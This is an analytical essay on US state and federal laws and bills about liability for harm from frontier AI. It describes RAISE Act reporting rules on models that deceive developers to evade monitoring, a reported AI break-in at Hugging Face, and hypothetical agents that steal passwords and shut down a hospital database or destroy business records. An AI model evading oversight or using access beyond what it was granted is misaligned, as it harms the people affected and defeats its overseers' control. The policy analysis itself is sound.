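Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave two main reasons for rejecting the bill. He thought a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

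The objection to regulating models by size has some merit, because a fixed minimum cost would exempt a dangerous model that a company had trained cheaply. The trade associations had made the same point in April. But this is a reason to cover more models, which Newsom didn't propose.

His objection about settings applies better to misuse and ordinary errors than to misalignment. The hospital's agent was doing billing, a basic function, when it shut down the database that held the medication orders. A capable agent can act outside the setting its owner chose for it, so a law based only on intended use could miss the danger.

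In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He didn't object to making developers liable, but he didn't say whether a careless developer would count as a bad actor. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) mentions the industry's opposition in its headline, but the message doesn't show how much that opposition influenced him. It also doesn't suggest that he spared developers from liability because their AI systems were hard to control.

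The governor asked a group of researchers to help develop new rules. Fortune (2024) reported that the group would be led by Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI scientist who had opposed SB 1047 and whose AI company had raised $230 million. Wiener called the veto a setback for "oversight of massive corporations", according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*. In a statement that Michigan Public (2024) quoted, he said the veto left companies building an extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". Ordinary tort law still applied to them, as he had told the Assembly in June, but a court would have to decide after an accident what a careful developer should have done.

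## Later frontier-AI laws and bills that dropped or limited liability

By the end of 2025, California and New York both had laws about the kinds of catastrophe that SB 1047 was meant to prevent. These laws mostly required developers to produce documents, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to take reasonable care. Other bills went further and offered developers protection in court. If warnings about uncontrollable AI do lead lawmakers to treat companies leniently, the effect should be visible in these laws and bills.

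A law that only requires disclosure leaves an injured person as free to sue for negligence as before, whereas an immunity blocks the lawsuit. Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* covers a statute that gives individuals no new right to sue but doesn't take away a right they already had, though the title could be read as describing an immunity.

### California's SB 53

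The researchers whom Newsom had asked for advice published their report in June 2025, and Wiener built its recommendations into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed later that year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July staff analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), calls the bill's approach "light-touch". A large developer must publish a plan explaining how it tests for and reduces catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. The plan must cover certain topics, but the bill sets no standard for how safe a model has to be.

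The final law omitted SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It also omitted the duty to be able to shut a model down; the committee had proposed only that developers disclose whether they could. The committee also proposed yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law did not include them.

SB 53 keeps the idea of a duty of care in one sentence of its preamble, where the legislature found that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care" (reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This finding creates no duty, but a plaintiff's lawyer could quote it to a judge deciding what a careful developer owes the public.

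Only the Attorney General can sue for the law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026). The state can seek the penalty when a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own published plan. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that whistleblowers can also sue if a company violates their rights.

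In the invented case of the office agent that did $600 million of damage, suppose the developer's plan promised to hold back any agent that used stolen passwords in testing, and managers released this one anyway. Under SB 1047, the developer could have owed $640 million. Under SB 53, it would owe up to $1 million (0.25% of what it spent on computing power) for breaking its plan, and nothing for the damage. If it had promised only to study such test results, and had done so, it would owe no penalty. A company can therefore lower its exposure to penalties by promising less. The businesses that lost their records could still sue for negligence, and the published plan would help them show which precautions the developer had thought necessary.

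Safety advocates didn't oppose this move away from liability. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, sponsored SB 53 together with the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that it did so after reflecting on SB 1047's failure. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed SB 53.

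This outcome gives some support to critics of control framing. After years of warning about catastrophe, advocates settled for a law under which a careless developer risks a fine too small to matter much to it. But the lighter approach resulted from the veto and an argument about evidence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed the case for restraint to people who thought the evidence of danger was still too thin to justify regulation. Those people doubted the warnings, so it is hard to blame the warnings for what the doubters achieved. The bill did address loss of control. Its July text listed evading a developer's control among a model's dangerous capabilities, and required developers to report any loss of control that hurt people or damaged property.

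### New York's RAISE Act before and after its amendments

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version kept the strongest part of SB 1047. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it barred large developers from releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage, a higher threshold than SB 1047's. It could come from weapons of mass destruction or from a model that acted "with no meaningful human intervention" and did something that would be a crime if a human did it.

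IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the Attorney General could seek up to $10 million in penalties for a first violation of the Act and $30 million for later ones. Victims couldn't sue under the Act, but it didn't limit other laws, so they could still have sued for ordinary negligence.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in late 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amendments removed the ban on deployment and cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million, figures given in *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. They also created a developer-funded office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive reports and write rules.

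| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a dangerous model | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Who can seek penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Damages for the harm itself | Yes, through the Attorney General | No | No | No |

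The amended Act still addresses misalignment, but through reporting requirements. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists two kinds of misalignment incident that developers must report. One is a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The other is a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The $600 million agent would not count as a loss of control under this definition, because it injured nobody. According to IRMI, developers must also send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models, by default every three months.

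New York is the clearest example of a ban that was dropped between a bill's passage and its final text. It is weaker evidence of why the ban was dropped, because the amended text would look the same whether legislators had yielded to companies' lobbying or had wanted one set of rules for both states. The new wording doesn't excuse a developer on the grounds that its model was hard to control, and people hurt by a model kept whatever claims they already had.

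### The shield OpenAI backed in Illinois

Illinois SB 3444, introduced in February 2026 by Democratic state senator Bill Cunningham, would have barred such liability claims against AI developers. OpenAI backed the bill that spring, which PPC Land (2026) described as a notable shift for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills.

Under the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, it had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its tests, though it could redact trade secrets from both documents. A developer with a similar protocol would also count as complying if it agreed to follow the European Union's safety requirements or let a federal agency evaluate its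 models. Read literally, this alternative might even have excused recklessness, because it satisfied the clause containing both the recklessness condition and the protocol and reporting requirements, but a court would probably have refused to read it that way.

The Illinois bill defined critical harm in almost the same words as the RAISE Act, which New York had passed the previous June, with the same minimums of 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage. But it used the definition to identify harms that developers would not be liable for, whereas New York's legislators had used it to identify harms that developers must not risk.

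Under SB 3444, the developer of the agent that did $600 million of damage could owe the full amount if it had been careless, because the damage would fall below the bill's minimum. If the same carelessness had caused $1.2 billion of damage, the developer would owe nothing, provided it had published its documents. The bill would have removed the deterrent at $1 billion, a sum that the largest developers could afford.

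The rule on autonomous conduct comes closer than anything else in these texts to what the critics describe. Outside the weapons cases, the shield applied only if the model had acted with "no meaningful human intervention". SB 1047 would have required the Attorney General to prove a lack of oversight as part of a case against the developer, whereas under SB 3444 proving it would have helped the developer. A company that left its agent to work alone could therefore have been better protected than one whose staff had approved each step, although leaving a dangerous agent alone might itself have been reckless.

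According to AI Directory, which relayed reporting by Wired, OpenAI argued that the bill could reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses in Illinois use AI. This argument was about access to a useful product and didn't require OpenAI to claim that nobody could control its models. However, the bill would have helped the company most in cases where nobody had controlled them.

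Some of the bill's clearest opponents share the worry about misalignment. Weil told Fortune (2026) that the bill's approach was "pretty indefensible". Drexel law professor Anat Lior said in the same article that liability for highly dangerous activities doesn't usually depend on the defendant's state of mind, and that it would be very hard to prove a company had intentionally caused an AI disaster. Anthropic also opposed the bill and lobbied Cunningham to change it.

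SB 3444 never left committee. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the Senate extended the committee deadline three times and then, on 22 May, sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee, where it had started.

That same month the legislature passed a different bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July. The Daily Herald reported that it mirrors the California and New York laws and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It requires a yearly outside audit, which California had considered and dropped. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. OpenAI's support for both a liability shield and an audit law in the same session fits Wiener's suspicion in 2024 that companies objected more to being sued than to being tested, though one company's lobbying in one state doesn't prove it.

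### How California's SB 813 lost its immunity clause

California also considered a shield, but the law it finally passed under the same bill number contains almost none of it. State senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for private bodies to certify AI models and applications. The March 2025 version made certification an affirmative defence to every claim except intentional misconduct, meaning it would have defeated the claim even if the plaintiff proved everything else. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that the defence would have protected both the AI's developer and the companies and people using it. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified driving software but puts its cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could recover nothing from the company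 or the developer.

Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the certifiers and told the committee that only a handful of other organisations were qualified. The bill offered developers immunity as an incentive to seek a certificate. Consumer lawyers and children's advocates opposed the bill because of the immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet also opposed it, but they complained that its criteria were vague and that it kept industry out of the certifying bodies.

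A group of academics and civil society experts came close to the argument that critics of control framing expect when they used AI's unpredictability to support SB 813. They wrote that it was "incredibly difficult" to envision what AI would be able to do, which made it hard for government agencies to regulate, and that independent experts should therefore set the standards. At the time, the bill paired those standards with immunity from liability for developers, but the group cited unpredictability as a reason for flexible standards, not for blocking lawsuits.

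The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff also assumed that no certifier could anticipate every risk of a complex system, but they concluded that the law should therefore keep developers liable for carelessness. Arguing against the immunity, they quoted the Future of Life Institute's pause letter at length, including its question about risking "loss of control of our civilization", and said that potentially existential risks called for stronger incentives to be careful. The bill's author then dropped the immunity.

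In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption of due care. A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified model had been careful until someone produced admissible evidence to the contrary. This would have protected developers much less than immunity, because a plaintiff in a negligence case has to produce evidence of carelessness anyway. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) records that the Judiciary Committee then approved the bill 10–0.

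By the summer of 2026, the bill had dropped the presumption too. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme for setting audit standards, to which the committee added a clause about evidence. Fathom still sponsored the bill, and the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet still opposed it. Encode and the Secure AI Project offered to support it if legislators amended it. Encode's requested amendment concerned who would appoint the members of a new commission.

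Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives audited developers no immunity and no presumption in their favour. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor examined the system under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The Consumer Attorneys of California had pointed out in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company followed good safety standards, so this clause mostly confirms existing practice. It may also help plaintiffs, because if the auditors found a fault and the company ignored it, the audit would be evidence of carelessness.

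Companies don't have to commission an audit, and failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself make them liable. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary and flexible. A developer that skips the audit loses only evidence that might have helped it in court.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

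On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its draft of a federal AI safety law. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators would regularly review each developer and would have 72 hours to tell the department if they found an imminent risk of the kinds the bill covers.

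Under Anthropic's proposed bill, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it. Anthropic had a recent reason to want a judge involved, since the Trump administration had forced it in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

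The draft would also pre-empt, or override, some state laws. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* lists those on disclosing risks, third-party audits and reporting critical incidents. These are the main contents of SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which Anthropic had supported or could already accept. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports the plan alongside the company's June statement that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law".

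The main dispute was whether this counts as a strong federal law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the government couldn't step in over a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, and that the bill didn't cover harms such as AI-powered fraud.

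Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied on social media that the threshold came directly from California law and "does not absolve companies of liability". He said the draft preserved the states' common law on liability and let them keep laws on whistleblowers and child protection. The blogger who had supported SB 1047 quoted him at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

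Cimino's answer is sound on liability. The threshold determines when the government may stop a model, so victims could still sue the developer for negligence after a $600 million accident or a $2 billion one. SB 3444 would have barred the suit over the $2 billion accident. His further claim that the threshold leaves the government's other tools alone is less convincing. That may be true of the threshold itself, but according to Politico, a separate clause would stop every other federal agency from suspending a model.

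His promise also covered only common law, which is made by judges. A state that wanted to hold developers liable without proof of fault would probably have to pass a statute, as Weil came to expect. The reported list of overridden rules does not mention such statutes, and Cimino said that ambiguities in the draft favoured the states. Still, a developer facing a new strict-liability law would have good reason to argue that Congress had overridden it, and clear wording in the bill could prevent that argument.

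Cimino defended the limits by saying that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, and that some members of Congress had deep reservations about any law that didn't restrain state or federal regulation. He didn't argue that AI was too unpredictable for anyone to be held responsible for it. Loss of control was one of the government's three grounds for acting, and it was also why thezvi thought the draft was too weak. He argued that courts can weigh ordinary workplace dangers against their benefits, but a permanent loss of control can't be undone, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

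He also complained that an incident like the Hugging Face break-in would fall below the threshold, though any reasonable person would expect a company to report it. This conflates two parts of the draft. The threshold applies to blocking a model, whereas Cimino said that developers would have to report when a model broke containment and got into outside systems, whatever the damage. The break-in had widened the proposal to let a court halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model. Even thezvi called that a big improvement, which he thought had been politically impossible before the summer's incidents.

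## Model bills from safety groups that impose strict liability

Weil came to think that legislatures were more likely than judges to make AI developers pay for harm even without proof that they were careless. Two safety groups have written bills that would do this, and Rhode Island legislators introduced another with Weil's support. None has become law, but they are useful evidence of what people worried about misalignment ask for before a governor has influenced the wording.

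### A licensing bill with liability attached

In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington, proposed the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a model bill that would have created a federal agency to license advanced AI. The agency would have issued separate permits for owning the hardware, training a model, holding its weights and deploying it. The group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, said in its *Release* (2024) that private AI companies lack the right incentives to deal with the risk fully.

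*RTFB*, by the blogger thezvi, goes through the bill section by section. By his account, developers would have owed a duty of care and faced strict liability, jointly and severally, with possible punitive damages. Both the government and private individuals could have sued. Developers could not have defended themselves by arguing that they had published the model openly or that nobody could have foreseen the misalignment. The rule against the unforeseeability defense directly contradicts the exoneration claim, and it came from people who also wanted the president to have emergency powers over dangerous AI.

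The bill excused "bona fide error", and a court could have read that phrase broadly enough to undo much of the rest. A company whose model misbehaved after thorough testing would surely call it an honest mistake, and the parties would again be arguing about how careful the company had been. The bill dealt better with developers that can't pay damages, since the agency could have made insurance a condition of a permit.

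Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the whole proposal an unconstitutional system of prior restraint. thezvi liked most of it but suspected that the liability rules went too far. The draft had no congressional sponsor when it came out, according to a news report quoted in a post also titled *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). A year later the group published a revised bill that tied permits to private audits and kept the liability reform, as described in the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025).

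### Rhode Island's bill treats the model like an employee

Representative Lauren Carson and Senator Victoria Gu, both Democrats, sponsored Rhode Island's bill in early 2025. Gu said it was about what happens when an AI system "misbehaves and does something harmful that the user never intended". The Rhode Island General Assembly's press release, *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), quotes Weil supporting the bill and complaining of "powerful but poorly controlled AI systems" whose makers risk other people's safety. The release doesn't credit him with drafting the bill, though it is close to what he had been asking for. *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024) called SB 1047 an important first step that fell short, and argued for strict liability instead. The Rhode Island bill combined SB 1047's size thresholds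 with strict liability.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025) would let a victim who wasn't a user of the model recover from its developer if two conditions were met. The model must have done something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult of sound mind had done it, and neither the user nor any company that had modified the model must have intended that conduct or been able to reasonably anticipate it. Where a tort depends on state of mind, the court would presume that the model had the state of mind a person acting the same way would have had. The developer could rebut this presumption, but not by arguing that AI systems have no mental states.

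The closest familiar rule makes an employer pay for wrongs an employee commits at work. The employer is liable however carefully it hired and trained the employee, but only if the employee did something wrong. Similarly, the bill makes the developer liable regardless of its own care, but only if the system's conduct would count as fault in a human. If a child runs in front of a self-driving car too late for any driver to stop, the developer owes nothing, because the car met the standard of care for a human driver. A second defence covers what the bill calls a "capabilities failure", where the system merely does its job less well than the user hoped. This might apply to a diagnostic model that misses a tumour a competent radiologist would also have missed.

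Under this bill, the injured patient could sue over the hospital's billing agent, but the hospital couldn't because it was the user. A person who found an administrator's password and shut down a database to speed up his own work would be at least negligent, so the patient wouldn't need to know how the developer had tested the agent.

The developer's best defense would be that the hospital could reasonably have anticipated what happened. This is a serious flaw in the 2025 text, because each new report of an agent stealing passwords makes the next theft easier for a customer to anticipate, and so makes strict liability easier for the developer to avoid. In a negligence case, the same reports would count against the developer.

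Carson's second attempt, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), fixed this by letting the developer escape liability only if the user or an intermediary intended the conduct or was negligent. It also let users sue. But it dropped the size thresholds, so anyone who fine-tuned a model could be strictly liable. The 2026 bill would have applied to a medical-billing start-up run by two Brown University students, which business groups had said the 2025 bill wouldn't cover, if the students had fine-tuned a model.

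It also made both defences "absolute", meaning that they would defeat claims under the common law and existing statutes as well. Suppose a company leaves a cheap fix for night-time crashes out of its driving software, and the software still drives as carefully as a competent person. An injured cyclist who can prove that leaving out the fix was careless might win today, but would lose under the 2026 bill. The bill was meant to help victims, yet it would have removed some claims they can already bring. This supports the critics, but only slightly, because the immunity would protect models that behave acceptably, not models that nobody can control.

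### A trade group objects to treating software as a person

TechNet, the technology trade group, opposed both versions. In its letter on the second, Gilrein (2026) objected that the presumption about mental states "improperly anthropomorphizes AI systems", which "do not possess intent, knowledge, or purpose" and only generate outputs from statistical patterns.

Here legislators treated software as if it were a person in order to make the company pay, and the companies' lobbyist answered that it was only software. The Stochastic Parrots researchers might have agreed with much of that answer, but they thought that describing software as a person shifts blame away from companies. The Progressive Policy Institute (2025), arguing against private lawsuits in state AI bills generally, likewise wrote that AI "is just a tool" and that existing law already covers its misuse. Modest descriptions of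 AI can evidently serve people who want less liability. This doesn't refute the critics, who want both modest descriptions and accountable companies, but it suggests that how AI is described doesn't by itself determine who is liable.

Gilrein also argued that liability "regardless of the degree of care" removes the reason to invest in safety. This is wrong as economics, because a developer that pays for every accident saves money each time it prevents one. Strict liability does remove legal credit for precautions that fail, and companies may well care about that. His complaint that nobody has defined a human standard of care for a general-purpose model is stronger, because the same model might act as a bookkeeper and a nurse within an hour, and a jury would first have to decide which job it was doing.

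A Rhode Island Senate committee set the 2025 bill aside for further study that March, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025), and it died with the session. The 2026 bill also failed, according to Castro's *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI* (2026), but the state enacted narrower rules that year on AI companions, AI in therapy and AI that writes up medical visits. A New York bill with nearly the same terms as the first Rhode Island bill went to an Assembly committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025).

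### The ARCH Act

In 2024 the Future of Life Institute proposed sorting AI systems by capability, with strict liability for the most advanced and a rebuttable presumption of negligence for the next tier. Its model bill of July 2026 instead sorts cases mainly by the amount of harm.

Alex Tsalidis, in *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, offers state legislatures a text that declares the development, training and release of a frontier model to be abnormally dangerous. One sentence of statute would thereby settle the doubts about common usage that Ramakrishnan raised. The rule applies to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run, a figure left in square brackets for each state to adjust. They would be strictly liable for "catastrophic harm", which means any of these:

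- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness in at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of anything else whose disruption would be debilitating to the state
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

If several frontier developers contributed to the model, for example if one trained it and another extended its abilities, a victim could recover full damages from any of them. The developers could then divide the damages among themselves according to how much each had contributed to the harm. Companies that deploy, resell or host the model are not liable under the Act, and neither are its users or universities, unless the same managers control both them and the developer.

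Victims could sue individually or as a class, for up to six years after discovering the injury. A developer couldn't force them into arbitration, rely on a contract that capped its liability, or enforce a clause making a customer reimburse it. State attorneys general could seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap where the harm was to critical infrastructure. It isn't clear what would count as a violation. The private lawsuits also depend on a "violation" of Section 5, but that section imposes liability without forbidding anything. A judge could probably work around the wording, though any state that adopts the bill should fix it.

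No state appears to have introduced the ARCH Act by October 2026, and it seems to have drawn no detailed published criticism. The closest substitute for such criticism is the arguments over Rhode Island's bills.

### Section 4 and the autonomy defence

Section 4 provides that an AI model is not a legal person and can't own property or be a party to a lawsuit. In cases brought under the Act, a developer can't defend itself by arguing that the model "acted autonomously, acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design", or that it had intelligence, understanding or intent.

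Strict liability already ignores fault, but a developer could still deny that it caused the harm. In tort law, another person's independent and unforeseeable act can break the chain of causation, and a company might argue that a decision nobody programmed should have the same effect. Section 4 rules out that argument. It also prevents a company from asking a jury to put, say, 60 per cent of the blame on the model, which has no money to pay its share.

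The ARCH Act also does not require a victim to show that humans had lost control of the model. Whether anyone was supervising it is irrelevant under the act, though it could have mattered under SB 1047 and Illinois's SB 3444. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) had earlier made a similar recommendation to Congress, that the law should hold a person or company responsible when a model acts without human oversight.

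Section 4(b) of the ARCH Act bars developers from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but only in actions "under this Act". California's AB 316 already bars that defense in ordinary civil cases. In a state without such a law, a developer whose model had killed 20 people could still raise it in an ordinary civil case.

The bill's finding that every catastrophic harm follows from decisions by the model's developers goes further than Section 4. It bluntly rejects the exoneration claim, but it isn't quite true. A terrorist who uses a model to make a pathogen has also made a decision, and so has a hospital that gives a billing agent access to its medication system. Johnson and Verdicchio would also have counted the people who install and monitor a system. The finding recognizes the developers' role but leaves out everyone else's. It wouldn't bind a court on the facts of a case, although a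 judge might use it to interpret the rest of the Act.

### The companion bill on defective products

The institute published a second model bill in the same month, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, which covers harm of any size. It treats a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer, and it bars the autonomy defence in the same words as the first bill. The two bills differ on most other points.

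| | ARCH Act | Product liability bill |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum harm | 100 deaths, 500 injuries, $1 billion of property damage or disrupted infrastructure | None |
| Who can owe damages | Frontier developers | Developers, distributors and deployers |
| What the victim proves | Causation | Causation and a defect |
| If someone else alters the model | No special defence | Developer can escape by proving that an alteration it couldn't reasonably foresee caused the harm |
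| Records | No duty | Six years; a court may assume the worst about missing ones |

The product bill would require a court deciding whether a model is defective to consider whether it gave "a genuine capacity for a natural person to understand, direct, and countermand" what it was doing. An off switch that nobody could reach in time would not protect the developer. A developer that argued its model had been impossible to control would therefore be giving the court evidence of a defect.

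The patient in the hospital case would have a claim under this bill but not under the ARCH Act. Her lawyer would ask whether the agent could have paused for approval before it used a password, and whether hospital staff could have stopped it once it started. She might recover from the hospital as well as the developer. But the bill keeps each state's existing tests for a design defect. Where those tests require a reasonable alternative design, she would still face the problem that made Weil give up on product liability. Tsalidis reduces that problem a little by providing that following the state of the art doesn't by itself prove a model sound.

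The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) gives an inconsistent summary of who would be liable under the institute's model bill. It says that liability "only falls on frontier AI developers" but then lists distributors and deployers among those who can share it. The second statement matches the bill, so a small business that deploys another company's model could share liability. Maryland legislators proposed a product-liability bill for AI before the institute did, and the Maryland General Assembly's text also lets courts hold developer and deployer jointly liable.

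### Below $1 billion, and above what a company has

The ARCH Act would not cover the office agent that destroyed $600 million of records, unless their loss disrupted critical infrastructure. The businesses that lost the records would have to prove carelessness or a defect. If the loss were $1.2 billion, they could recover the full amount without proving either, but only if a court accepted that deleted data is damaged property, and it might not. SB 3444 would have excused the developer from liability above the same damage threshold.

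Under the ARCH Act, a company pays nothing extra for the near misses that Hanson and Weil wanted to penalise, even if it has several.

Separate events can together meet the thresholds for deaths and injuries. Deaths count towards the 100 if they occur within twelve months and come from any of one developer's models. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) compares frontier development to blasting and uses a bioweapon as its example, but a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could reach 100 deaths a year through separate suicides and bad medical advice. Its developer would then be strictly liable for all of them, while a smaller company with a more dangerous chatbot might not be. A family bereaved in January would have to wait to see whether enough other people died by December for strict liability to apply. The institute may intend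 this, but if so, the bill is much broader than its title suggests.

The Act does nothing about a developer that runs out of money. It doesn't require insurance, and it leaves punitive damages to existing state law. Joint liability helps only when another frontier developer worked on the same model, unlike the industry-wide scheme proposed in Lawfare. Tsalidis justifies the bill partly by finding that victims and deployers can't absorb or insure such losses, but the developer can't absorb or insure the worst of them either. The Act is most useful for losses between $1 billion and the developer's total worth, which is a wide range for the largest developers.

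### Whether customers would take less care

The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) argued that a model's original developer can see little of how customers use it, and that deployers are often best placed to manage the risks. This objection applies with more force to the ARCH Act than to the bill the coalition was opposing.

Suppose a hospital chain could spend $1 million on restricting its AI agents' permissions, cutting the chance of a $2 billion disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The precaution would save $10 million in expected harm. But most victims would sue the developer, since they wouldn't have to prove fault, so the chain might decide not to take the precaution. It would still face some risk of liability, because the Act preserves negligence claims against it.

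The precaution is worth up to $10 million to the developer, though, and the developer can require it by contract and cut off customers who ignore it. But the developer can't make a careless customer reimburse it. The bill relies on developers to police their customers. That seems reasonable for an agent running on the developer's own servers, where the developer can see what the agent is doing. The coalition's point is weakest there and much stronger for a model that customers download and run themselves.

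### Proving that the model did it

Victims would still have to prove causation. The labs that hold the evidence of negligence also hold many of the logs that would show which model took which action. If an agent that uses models from three companies deletes a victim's file, the victim has to find out whose model did it. The ARCH Act has no rule about keeping such logs. Adding the companion bill's duty to keep them for six years would be an easy improvement.

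Gilrein made a related objection in Rhode Island, that nobody can trace an injury to a specific development decision. Neither the Rhode Island bill nor the ARCH Act requires victims to do this. They only have to connect the injury to the model. Causation will usually be easier to show for a misaligned agent than for the institute's example of a bioweapon, where the developer can argue that the attackers would have succeeded using a textbook instead.

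### Models that anyone can download

Under the ARCH Act, a developer that publishes a model's weights would be strictly liable for five years for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from any copy or derivative, though it couldn't recall those copies or see how people used them. If a small company fine-tuned a copy for a few thousand dollars and removed its safeguards, the original developer would owe the damages for any such harm. The small company would be exempt under the Act but could still be sued for negligence. Gilrein (2025) exaggerated in predicting that Rhode Island's much milder bill would "completely foreclose the possibility of open-sourcing large models", but the ARCH Act might well have this effect on American companies with a lot to lose, and some of its supporters would be content with that.

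The ARCH Act is in one respect more lenient toward open models than closed ones. A company that keeps its model private is liable for all catastrophic harm, with no reference to foreseeability and no five-year limit. Mackenzie Arnold had warned, in a statement hosted on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, that if the law punishes companies for letting thieves steal their weights but not for publishing them, a company can avoid liability by publishing. Under the ARCH Act, publication still brings five years of strict liability, but a developer with an ageing model would have some reason to release it to start the five-year period.

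The foreseeability condition is also in tension with Section 4, which bars a developer from pleading that its model acted unexpectedly. After an open release, the victim must show that the harm was reasonably foreseeable. A court could reconcile the two by asking only whether the general type of harm was foreseeable, as Weil recommends. If it asked whether the model's specific action was foreseeable, developers of open models would regain part of the defence that Section 4 removes.

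## Whether a developer can plead that the AI acted on its own

California has already banned the autonomy defence, as the Future of Life Institute's model bills would. Under *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant in a civil case "may not assert, that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Baker Botts gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2026.

The ban covers anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system. It has no minimum size or cost, so it applies to everything from search engines to frontier models, as committee staff pointed out in *AB 316 (Krell)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). In the hospital case, neither the developer nor the hospital could tell a California jury that the billing agent alone was to blame.

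### The defences that AB 316 leaves

The statute expressly lets a defendant offer evidence about causation and foreseeability, argue that another "person or entity" was at fault, and raise any other affirmative defence. A company might argue that its model is an "entity" and ask the jury to assign the model a share of the fault. A judge would probably refuse to allow this, since it would let the company use the defence the statute bars, that the AI acted on its own.

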